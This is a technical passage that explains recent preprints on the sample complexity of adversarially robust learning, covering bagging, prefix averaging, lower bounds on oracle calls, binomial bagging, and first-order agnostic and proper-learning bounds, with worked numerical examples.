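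$$\sum_{t=m/4}^{m-1}\frac{M}{t+1} \;\le\; M\ln 4 \approx 1.39\,M,$$

and a second Chernoff bound gives $W \le 2.15\,M + 1.22\ln(2/\delta)$, again with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Substituting this into the first inequality and dividing by the number of predictors, $3m/4$, gives the theorem.

The average has to leave out the first quarter of the data. If $t$ started at 1, the sum of $1/(t+1)$ would grow like $\ln m$, because the earliest predictors train on very little data. At $m=1{,}000$ it would be about 6.5 instead of 1.39. Aden-Ali and colleagues trace the idea of counting only later mistakes to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth in 1988. They call their method suffix averaging because it averages the last part of the sequence of predictors, although each predictor trains on a prefix of the data.

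The argument requires only that the loss lie between 0 and 1, so it applies unchanged to robust errors. The exact bagged vote also meets the condition on order because it averages over all bootstrap samples.

### From an average to a vote that a computer can produce

Prefix averaging bounds the average risk of many bagged votes, but the learner has to output one classifier, so Montasser averages the votes. To leave some margin, an example counts as bad for a prefix if at least one eighth of the classifiers in the prefix's exact bagged vote are wrong at the same perturbation. The leave-one-out argument still works with this stricter condition, and only the constant grows.

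Suppose that at some perturbation of an example, at least a quarter of all classifiers are wrong when we average over all prefixes. Let $q$ be the share of prefixes for which the example is bad. The share of wrong classifiers is at most 1 for these prefixes and below $1/8$ for the others, so

$$q + \frac{1-q}{8} \;\ge\; \frac14, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q \ge \frac17.$$

The probability of such an example is therefore at most seven times the average that prefix averaging controls.

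The full average runs over far too many bootstrap samples. The prefix of length 999 alone has $999^{999}$, a number with almost 3,000 digits. The thinning argument from 2019 shows that $N = O(d^* + \log(1/\delta))$ random bootstrap samples are enough to keep the share of wrong classifiers within $1/8$ of its value in the full collection, at every point simultaneously. Wherever fewer than a quarter of the full collection are wrong, fewer than three eighths of the drawn classifiers are wrong, so their majority vote is right.

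In the 2019 proof, $d^*$ affected the number of examples because the compression bound grew with the number of classifiers in the thinned vote. Here the full average has low robust risk before thinning, and thinning preserves this, so $d^*$ affects only the number of RERM runs.

### Which factors disappear

The table compares the realizable bounds at $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, without constants or $\delta$:

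| Method | Factor multiplying $d/\varepsilon$ | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, $d^*=10$ | $d^*$ and a logarithm | 92,000 |
| Compression, $d^*=2{,}047$ | $d^*$ and a logarithm | 30 million |
| One RERM run, $k=1{,}000$ | $\log k\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 32,000 |
| RERM on a grid, 784 pixels, tolerance $\gamma=0.5$ | $p\log(1+1/\gamma)$ and a logarithm | 5 million |
| Bagging | none | 1,000 |

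The factor $\log k$ disappears because the output is a vote. The factor is still unavoidable for proper learners on some classes. The grid learner also had an easier task than bagging, because its error is compared only with that of classifiers that face a stronger adversary.

The constants are large. If the unspecified $c$ in the second-moment lemma were 1, the proof would guarantee 1% robust risk only from about 14 million examples. The 2019 compression proof needs about 3.5 billion with $d^*=10$ and the unspecified constant in uniform convergence also set to 1, so bagging improves the actual sample count as well as the order of growth.

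Montasser reports using ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of the preprint's ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the realizable bound by a different argument, which is important corroboration given the use of AI tools.

In the agnostic setting, Montasser uses the bagging learner inside the 2019 reduction. The excess robust risk is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log^2 m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

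Both logarithms come from the reduction. Solving for $m$ gives about $d\log^2(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. At $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 4.8 million, compared with 100,000 for ordinary learning. Applying the 2019 compression scheme directly requires 9 million examples if the dual dimension $d^*$ is also 10, and about 3 billion if $d^*=2{,}047$, so the improvement is substantial only when $d^*$ is large.

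### Fewer RERM calls, but not a constant number

The 2019 learner needs on the order of $m^d$ oracle calls, which is more than $10^{23}$ for $m=1{,}000$ and subsets of size 10. Bagging needs on the order of $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ calls in the realizable setting and $d^*(\log m+\log(1/\delta))$ in the agnostic one. The calls in the realizable setting can also run in parallel because no bootstrap sample depends on the result of another, whereas each round of boosting depends on the result of the previous one.

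In ordinary learning, a vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal, whatever $d^*$ is. Montasser proves that a robust learner can need at least $d^*$ RERM calls if it knows $H$ only through the classifiers that RERM returns. For all $d$ and $m$, there are an input space, a perturbation map and a finite collection of classes with VC dimension $d$ and $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ with the following property. For any learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ RERM calls, there are a class in the collection and a realizable distribution for which the learner's robust risk after $m$ examples is above $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$.

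For example, when $d=1$, we have $d^*=3$, so the learner gets two calls. The class has $K$ classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and at every point all but at most one of them give the same label. Every combination of common label and exception occurs at some point. The input space consists of many blocks, each with one copy of all these points in a random arrangement that the learner doesn't know.

**The hidden target.** One classifier, the target, is robustly right on every example. Each example has a random block, a label $y$ chosen by a fair coin flip, and a random set $A$ of classifiers that never includes the target but includes each of the other classifiers with probability $2999/3000$. The adversary can replace the input with any point of the block where the common label is $y$ and the exception, if any, is in $A$. Every classifier in $A$ is robustly wrong on this example, because the adversary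 can present a point where that classifier is the exception, and all other classifiers are robustly right.

The probability that a given wrong classifier makes no robust error on $m$ examples is $3000^{-m}$. The construction has $K=3000^{m+1}$ classifiers, so on average about 3,000 wrong ones make no robust error, and the target cannot be told apart from them using the examples. Two calls therefore find the target with probability below $1/1000$.

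**The indistinguishable pair.** Suppose RERM returns $f_1$ and $f_2$. In every block, consider the point $u$ where the common label is 1 and $f_1$ is the exception, and the point $v$ where the common label is 0 and $f_2$ is the exception:

| | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | All other classifiers, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each returned classifier gives $u$ and $v$ the same label. Swapping the two points in a block without training examples does not change the classifiers' outputs there, so the learner cannot tell which is which. But the adversary can nearly always present $u$ when the label is 1 and $v$ when it is 0. The learner's output is therefore wrong about half the time, whatever labels it gives these two points. This holds for improper learners too, however they combine $f_1$ and $f_2$.

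A third classifier would change this, because no point has more than one exception, so the majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class is right at every perturbation. For general $d$, each point has up to $2^d-1$ exceptions. The learner can then split $d^*-1 = 2(2^d-1)$ returned classifiers into two halves, one serving as the exceptions at $u$ and the other as the exceptions at $v$, so the same ambiguity remains. With $d^*$ different classifiers, the exceptions are always a minority, so the majority vote is always right.

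RERM's choice of which surviving classifiers to return could reveal how the blocks are arranged. The proof prevents this by using a huge number of blocks. For $d=1$ and $m=10$, the construction has about 88 million blocks, while two answers carry at most 254 bits. On average, the answers therefore give almost no information about any one block, and the expected robust risk stays above 0.49. Since the risk is at most 1, it exceeds $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$.

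The class in the construction grows with $m$, although Montasser describes the number of calls as necessary regardless of the sample size. On any one of these classes, $m+2$ examples and a single call are enough to find the target with probability above 99.9%, because two more examples rule out practically every wrong classifier. The theorem shows that no single sample size works for all the classes with fewer than $d^*$ calls. It covers only classes with the largest possible dual dimension, so it does not show that halfspaces need many calls. A learner that knows $H$ could also do the minimisation without an oracle.

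With these limits, the theorem shows that robustness can raise the number of oracle calls from three to a number exponential in $d$. Hanneke and Shaeiri's preprint gives a second proof of the sample bound, but not of this lower bound on oracle calls.

### When only an ordinary learner is available

RERM is a strong oracle because it searches all perturbations of the training examples. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) studies robust learning with only black-box access to a non-robust learner for $H$, when each input has at most $k$ perturbations.

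Their reduction adds all perturbations of the training examples to the data and boosts the ordinary learner on the enlarged set. After $O(\log(mk))$ rounds, the vote is right on every perturbation, so this procedure can replace RERM. A second layer of boosting around it, with the 2019 compression argument, gives a robust learner whose sample complexity does not depend on $k$. The two layers together call the ordinary learner on the order of

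$$(\log m+\log k)^2+\log(1/\delta)$$

times. Montasser and colleagues also prove that some dependence on $k$ is unavoidable. For large $k$, they construct a perturbation map such that every reduction needs at least $\log k/\log(2/\varepsilon)$ calls on some class, if the training set has at most $k^9/8$ examples. This holds even when the classifiers that the ordinary learner can return form a class of VC dimension 1.

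For the greyscale images with $k=17^{784}$, the lower bound at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about 420 calls, and the upper bound, ignoring constants, is about 5 million. With RERM, the number of calls does not depend on $k$ and stays finite even when $k$ is infinite.

Bagging can also replace the outer layer of boosting. Montasser notes that the 2026 theorem improves earlier reductions of this kind. For this reduction, a direct calculation with the inner procedure's random choices fixed in advance gives a sample complexity of order $d\,d^*\log d^*/\varepsilon$, because the inner procedure returns votes of about $d^*$ classifiers, which form a richer class than $H$. At $d=d^*=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 23,000 examples, compared with 7 million from the 2020 formula. The number of calls for the greyscale images falls from about 5 million to 51,000. These figures omit constants.

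Both versions still require access to all the perturbations of a training example. In practice, adversarial training usually uses only an attack, which takes a classifier and an example and looks for a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong. Montasser and colleagues show that a reduction using only a perfect attack and ERM may have to run the attack $k$ times, even for a class of VC dimension 1. An online learner avoids this if it updates after each mistake and makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence of examples that some classifier in $H$ labels correctly. On the order of $\frac M\varepsilon\log\frac M\delta$ examples and attacks are then enough, independently of $k$. This condition is demanding, because even thresholds on the real line have no finite $M$.

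Under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, no reduction can be computationally efficient for every problem. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and others that, under these assumptions, some problems are easy to learn ordinarily but intractable to learn robustly. The bagging theorem implies that any such problem has either a very large dual dimension or an intractable RERM step.

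## A counting proof and the optimal agnostic bound (September 2026)

Montasser's agnostic bound still contains a squared logarithm, and his realizable proof relies on a second-moment lemma with an unspecified constant. A few weeks after his preprint, Hanneke and Shaeiri posted their own, which removes the logarithms from the agnostic bound and proves the realizable bound by counting subsets of the training data.

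They say they had all their results before Montasser's preprint became public. They also disclose that the main technical ideas came from a long exchange with two AI systems, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser also worked with ChatGPT, so the agreement between the two preprints is slightly weaker evidence than two entirely separate derivations would be. But the realizable proof is short enough to check by hand.

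### Binomial bagging

Binomial bagging runs RERM on every subset of the $m$ training examples and takes the majority vote of the resulting $2^m$ classifiers. Drawing one of these subsets at random is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each example and keeping the example on heads, so the subset's size follows a binomial distribution, which gives the method its name. Unlike a bootstrap sample, a subset never contains the same example twice.

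Let the score $b(x)$ be the share of the $2^m$ classifiers that output 1 at $x$. The vote outputs 1 wherever $b(x) \ge 1/2$. RERM must be deterministic, as in Montasser's theorem, and here it must also ignore the order of its examples.

In the earlier list of 100 centres, RERM always picked the first classifier with no robust training error, and a single run made 100 leave-one-out errors. With binomial bagging, if we leave out centre $i$, RERM picks the classifier that fails there only when the subset contains all earlier centres, which is true of a fraction $2^{-(i-1)}$ of the subsets. So all the classifiers are wrong on the first centre, half on the second and a quarter on the third. Ties go to label 1, which is correct here, so the vote is wrong only on the first centre.

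### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

Take any list of $m$ examples that some member of $H$ fits with no robust error. Let $q$ be the number of examples on which the vote trained on the other $m-1$ makes a robust error. For each such example $i$, choose one perturbation $z_i$ in $U(x_i)$ that the vote mislabels. These $q$ witnesses stay fixed for the rest of the proof.

Half of the $2^m$ subsets of the full list omit example $i$, and these are exactly the subsets used in the vote without example $i$. Since that vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. This holds for every witness, so the average number of witnesses at which a subset's classifier is wrong is at least $q/4$.

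Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least $q/5$ witnesses. Such a classifier is wrong on at most $q$ of them, and any other on fewer than $q/5$, so

$$g + \frac{1-g}{5} \;\ge\; \frac14, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g \ge \frac1{16}.$$

At least $2^m/16$ subsets thus make many errors. Sauer's lemma limits how varied these errors can be. With the labels fixed, the pattern of right and wrong on the witnesses is just the classifier's labelling of them with some entries swapped, so for $q \ge d$ there are at most $(eq/d)^d$ patterns. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors therefore comes from at least

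$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

subsets.

But few subsets can share such a pattern. RERM correctly labels every perturbation of its training examples, so a subset whose classifier is wrong at $z_i$ cannot contain example $i$. All subsets with this pattern must omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5} \;\le\; 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

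At $q = 60d$ the left-hand side is $2^{12d} = 4096^d$ and the right-hand side is about $16 \times 163.1^d$. For $d=1$ that is 4,096 against 2,610, so the inequality fails. Each further unit of $d$ multiplies the left side by 4,096 and the right side by only 163.1, so it fails for larger $d$ as well. It also fails for larger $q$, where the left side grows faster. Hence

$$q \le 60\,d.$$

If $d = 0$, all classifiers in $H$ are identical and $q = 0$. The constant 60 is a round number that works for every $d$. For $d = 10$, the inequality fails at $q = 349$, so there are at most 348 errors rather than 600.

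The size of $U(x)$ does not appear in the result because the proof needs only one perturbation of each example, fixed before individual subsets are considered. The dependence on $m$ cancels because both counts are proportional to $2^m$.

Taking logarithms of the inequality bounds $q$ by roughly $5d\log_2(eq/d)$. The logarithm contributes only a constant factor, because this bound also forces $q/d$ to be at most a constant. In the classical bound for consistent learners, the corresponding logarithm is of $m/d$ and grows with the data.

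Hanneke and Shaeiri also sketch an information-theoretic version of the argument. Every error at a witness shows that the subset omitted the corresponding example, so the errors reveal a number of coin flips proportional to $q$. But a pattern from a list of $(eq/d)^d$ possibilities carries at most $d\log_2(eq/d)$ bits, which is too few if $q$ is much larger than $d$.

### From the count to a sample size

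As with Montasser's learner, a bound on leave-one-out errors directly bounds the expected robust risk, which here is at most $60d/(m+1)$. Prefix averaging then makes the guarantee hold with high probability. The learner trains one binomial-bagging vote on each prefix of length $m/4$ to $m-1$ and outputs the majority of these votes. If the majority is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the votes are wrong there, so the majority's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the votes.

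With the constants that Montasser chose for prefix averaging, this gives a robust risk of at most

$$9.64\cdot\frac{60\,d + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 580,000 examples are enough. Montasser's proof needs about 14 million even if its unspecified constant is only 1. The figure is still roughly ten times what the classical bound requires for ordinary learning, 59,000, although that bound has an extra logarithm.

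As with Montasser's learner, a random selection can replace the full vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use on the order of $d^* + \log(m/\delta)$ RERM runs for each prefix, so their total number of runs, unlike Montasser's, grows with $m$.

### Why a vote at one half is too crude

In the agnostic setting, the goal is a robust risk of $R^*$ plus a small excess, where $R^*$ is the lowest robust risk of any hypothesis in $H$. The coefficient on $R^*$ should be 1, but taking a majority vote can make it larger.

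Let the loss of a score $b$ on an example be its largest error over the perturbations,

$$\bar\ell(b;(x,y)) = \max_{z\in U(x)} |b(z)-y|.$$

If the vote is wrong on an example, the loss there is at least one half, so the vote's robust risk is at most twice the average loss. The factor of two doesn't matter if the average loss goes to zero. But if the average loss approaches $R^* = 0.1$ as the amount of data grows, the bound on the vote's robust risk approaches 0.2 rather than 0.1.

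A threshold other than 0.5 can give a lower error. For example, suppose the score is 0.6 on a fifth of the data, where every label is 0, and equals the label on the rest. The average loss is 0.12. Thresholding at 0.5 gives an error of 0.2, while thresholding at 0.7 gives an error of 0.

Some threshold always has robust risk no greater than the average loss. To see this, draw a threshold $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. An example with label 0 is a robust error if its highest score in $U(x)$ is at least $u$, and one with label 1 is a robust error if its lowest score is below $u$. In both cases, the probability of an error equals the example's loss. The robust risk averaged over thresholds therefore equals the average loss, so at least one threshold does no worse.

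The learner has to find that threshold from data. It splits the sample into three blocks of $k = \lfloor m/3\rfloor$ examples, with at most two left over. It averages the binomial-bagging scores of the prefixes of lengths $k$ to $2k-1$ into one score, then picks the threshold with the fewest robust errors on the last block.

### The agnostic leave-one-out bound

The analysis again starts with a fixed list, now of $n$ examples, and leaves out each in turn. Let $r$ be the fewest robust errors any member of $H$ makes on the list. When example $i$ is left out, let $p_i$ be the loss on it from the score built from the others, and let $z_i$ be a perturbation where this loss occurs.

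The proof compares the errors of a random subset's RERM classifier on the subset with its errors on the omitted examples. On the subset, RERM makes at most as many robust errors as the best classifier for the full list, which makes $r/2$ there on average. Each example is omitted with probability $1/2$, so the average number of errors at the points $z_i$ on the omitted examples is half the sum of the $p_i$.

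The omitted errors minus the kept ones form a sum with random signs, plus for omitted and minus for kept. This is the kind of sum that Rademacher complexity measures. For a class of VC dimension $d$ it is at most of order $\sqrt{dn}$ on average, even for the member of $H$ that matches the signs best. Hence

$$\sum_i p_i \;\le\; r + C\sqrt{dn}$$

for a constant $C$. The coefficient on $r$ is 1, as required. But the second term grows with $n$, which is far too much when $r$ is small. With $d=10$, $n=100{,}000$ and $C=1$, it is 1,000, while the realizable proof allows at most 348 errors at any $n$.

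Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this growth by ignoring the first $\alpha$ of every loss, for some small $\alpha$. An example then counts only if $p_i > \alpha$, and it contributes $p_i - \alpha$. If $N$ examples count, the same argument applied to them alone gives a total of at most

$$r + C\sqrt{dN} - \alpha N \;\le\; r + \frac{C^2d}{4\alpha}.$$

The inequality holds because $\alpha N$ eventually exceeds $C\sqrt{dN}$, and the difference $C\sqrt{dN} - \alpha N$ is largest at $N = C^2d/(4\alpha^2)$. With $C=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the second term is now 25 for every $n$.

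Prefix averaging extends this bound from the list to fresh data, applying to truncated losses as it did to errors. The truncated loss of an averaged score is at most the average of the truncated losses, so the learner can average its scores instead of voting. The coefficient on $R^*$ rises only to $1+O(\alpha)$.

### Learning the threshold

Truncation introduces another factor of $1+O(\alpha)$ in the comparison with the best threshold. Averaging over thresholds between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ shows that the best threshold's robust risk is at most the average truncated loss divided by $1-2\alpha$.

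Choosing the threshold on held-out data is an ordinary one-dimensional learning problem, even though the errors are robust errors. Whether a threshold makes a robust error on an example depends only on the example's highest score over $U(x)$ if its label is 0, or its lowest if its label is 1. The adversary's effect on each example is therefore captured by one number, and the learner only has to choose the best threshold for these numbers.

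For this step, Hanneke and Shaeiri use a lemma by Mathiasen and colleagues, whose learner for ordinary agnostic problems also ends by choosing a threshold. The lemma avoids a logarithm of the sample size because the set of inputs that change label only grows as the threshold moves away from the best one in either direction. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) similarly combines leave-one-out learners with a held-out threshold, for classes whose members may leave some inputs unlabelled.

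The excess robust risk is now at most of order

$$\alpha R^* + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha\, m}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ lowers the first term and raises the second. They balance when $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(mR^*)}$, or a constant if $R^*$ is very small. Since $\alpha$ occurs only in the analysis, the learner doesn't use $R^*$ or $d$.

### The first-order bound

The result is the main theorem of the preprint. For every class of finite VC dimension, every perturbation map and every distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

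$$R_U(\text{output}) \;\le\; R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

If $R^* = 0$, only the last term remains, and it is at most $\varepsilon$ once $m$ is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. In general $R^*$ is at most 1, so the square root is at most $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/m}$. Both terms are then of order $\varepsilon$ or smaller once $m$ is of order

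$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Between these extremes, the required number of examples grows with $R^*$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, leaving out $C$ and $\delta$, the formula gives 1,000 examples at $R^*=0$, about 2,600 at $R^*=0.01$, about 12,000 at $R^*=0.1$ and about 52,000 at $R^*=0.5$. Montasser's agnostic bound gives 4.8 million regardless of $R^*$. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that combining the 2019 reduction with their own realizable learner would also leave extra logarithmic factors in the bound.

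The theorem settles how the sample size grows with $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $R^*$, but unlike the realizable proof, it doesn't give a usable sample size. The lemma on thresholds has a constant of 223,000, which the proof squares, so the argument would guarantee an excess of 1% only with more than a hundred trillion examples.

Without an adversary, the theorem reduces to the first-order bound of Mathiasen and colleagues. The binomial-bagging argument replaces their orientation of the one-inclusion graph but still depends on their threshold lemma.

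### Why no learner can do better for all maps

The orders $d/\varepsilon$ and $d/\varepsilon^2$, together with their terms in $\delta$, are optimal among bounds that hold for every map $U$, because such bounds must also hold for $U(x)=\{x\}$, where the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply.

The square-root term is optimal too. Suppose that $d$ points which $H$ shatters share a total probability of $2R^*$ equally, and that every classifier is right on the rest of the data. On each of the $d$ points, the label is a coin flip with a slight bias $\beta$ towards 0 or 1, which the learner has to discover. The best classifier has an error close to $R^*$, and each wrong guess about a bias adds $2\beta R^*/d$. A sample of size $m$ contains about $2R^*m/d$ draws of each point, which is too few to detect a bias below roughly $\sqrt{d/(2R^*m)}$. With $\beta$ at that level, the learner guesses wrong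 on a constant share of the points, and its excess error is of order

$$\beta R^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{R^*d}{2m}}.$$

Mathiasen and colleagues note that this lower bound follows from combining several constructions by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, though it does not appear in their works in this exact form.

These results don't give a lower bound for a particular map, which may require far fewer examples. For halfspaces through the origin on 784-pixel images, the theorem gives a bound of about 78,400 examples at $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the realizable setting, but about 1,000 are enough if the adversary can corrupt all but ten known pixels.

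The bounds also concern only the excess over $R^*$. A stronger adversary can raise $R^*$ itself, and no amount of data compensates for that.

### Conditions on U and RERM

A probability is defined only for measurable sets, and taking the worst case over an infinite set of perturbations can produce sets that are not measurable. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore assume that for every measurable set of inputs, the set of inputs that the adversary can move into it is also measurable. They also assume that the output of RERM and the highest and lowest scores over $U(x)$ are measurable functions of the sample and the input together. They point out that a finite VC dimension does not imply these conditions.

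If the set of possible inputs is countable, as with digital images, the conditions hold automatically. For real-valued inputs they restrict $H$, $U$ and how RERM breaks ties, but the proof requires nothing about worst cases over all of $H$. RERM must ignore the order of its examples, which is easy to ensure in the usual spaces by sorting them first. The preprint also allows $U(x)$ to be empty, in which case the example never counts as an error.

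### Proper learners and the projection number

Binomial bagging is improper, but it also helps proper learners for classes in which a single classifier can imitate the majority vote of several. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure of this property for ordinary learning, the projection number, in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. The projection number of $H$, written $\kappa$ here, is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of classifiers from $H$, possibly with repeats, some member of $H$ agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction $1/\kappa$ of them differ from it.

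Thresholds have $\kappa=2$, because the majority vote of several thresholds is their median. Intervals of every kind, including the empty one, have $\kappa=3$. The earlier vote of $[0,1]$, $[2,3]$ and $[0,3]$ shows why 2 is not enough, since no interval matches it even though only one of the three classifiers differs from the vote at any point from 0 to 3. At $\kappa=3$ an interval has to match the vote only where all three agree, and any interval inside $[0,3]$ does so. Halfspaces in $p$ dimensions have $\kappa = p+2$, which is $d+1$.

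A proper version of binomial bagging computes the classifiers for all subsets and outputs a member of $H$ that matches their lopsided votes. If this output is wrong at a perturbation $z$ of a left-out example, at least a share $1/\kappa$ of the subset classifiers must be wrong there. Otherwise the vote at $z$ would be correct with too few dissenters, and the output would match it. The counting proof works with $1/\kappa$ in place of one half and gives

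$$2^{q/(4\kappa)} \;\le\; 4\kappa\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d,$$

so $q$ is at most of order $\kappa d\log\kappa$.

Taking a majority vote over the prefix classifiers would make the output improper again, so the learner instead randomly samples on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$ of them and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out data. This works because at least half of the prefix classifiers have at most twice the average risk.

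For ordinary realizable learning, Bousquet and colleagues had proved that a proper learner succeeds with a number of examples of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2\,\big(d\log\kappa + \log(1/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Hanneke and Shaeiri lower this to

$$\frac{\kappa\, d\log\kappa + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

and show that the new bound also holds for robust learning with any perturbation map. For halfspaces in nine dimensions, $d=10$ and $\kappa=11$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, without constants or $\delta$, the old formula gives about 290,000 examples and the new one about 26,000.

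If the adversary adds vectors from a bounded symmetric convex set, the result of Cullina and colleagues gives a better bound of about 4,600 examples for a single RERM run on the same halfspaces. The new bound is useful for less regular maps, such as the one using points on a circle that made the robust loss class of halfspaces arbitrarily rich.

A factor of $\log\kappa$ remains and is sometimes unavoidable for proper learners. For every $d$ and every finite $\kappa$, Bousquet and colleagues construct a class on which proper learning, even without an adversary, requires at least on the order of $d\log(\min\{\kappa/d,\,1/\varepsilon\})/\varepsilon$ examples.

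The factor $\kappa$ in front of the logarithm is more doubtful. The earlier class, whose members fail on exactly 5 of 15 centres, has 3,003 members. A direct check gives $\kappa=3{,}003$, because the vote of all members outputs 1 everywhere, with exactly one member voting differently at each private point. The new bound is then about $24{,}000/\varepsilon$. But the union bound for finite classes shows that RERM needs only about $\ln(3{,}003)/\varepsilon$, or $8/\varepsilon$, examples, so the factor $\kappa$ is unnecessary for this class.

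No proper learner can robustly learn the joined class of 2019, so its projection number must be infinite, since a finite one would give it a proper robust learner. There is also a direct argument. Given $n \ge 3$ different classifiers from one block, at least $n-1$ of them output 1 at every point in the block's perturbation sets, so their vote is 1 throughout those sets. No member of the class outputs 1 on all of them, so $\kappa$ is at least $n$. Larger blocks allow any $n$, so $\kappa$ is infinite.

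The same reasoning applies to halfspaces whose boundary must pass within a fixed distance of the origin, for which Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that proper learning can fail. Take a circle around the origin with a radius slightly larger than that distance. Many such halfspaces can each cut off a different small arc of the circle. Only a few of them exclude any given point, so their vote contains the whole circle, but no single allowed halfspace does. In the plane, this restriction raises the projection number from 4 to infinity.

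A class with an infinite projection number can still be properly learnable for some perturbation maps. The class of classifiers that output 1 at exactly one whole number and 0 elsewhere has $\kappa=\infty$, because the vote of many of them is 0 everywhere and no classifier in the class is 0 everywhere. Its VC dimension is 1, so ERM still learns it when there is no adversary. Adding the classifier that always outputs 0 lowers $\kappa$ to 2, and the new bound then guarantees a proper robust learner for every perturbation map.
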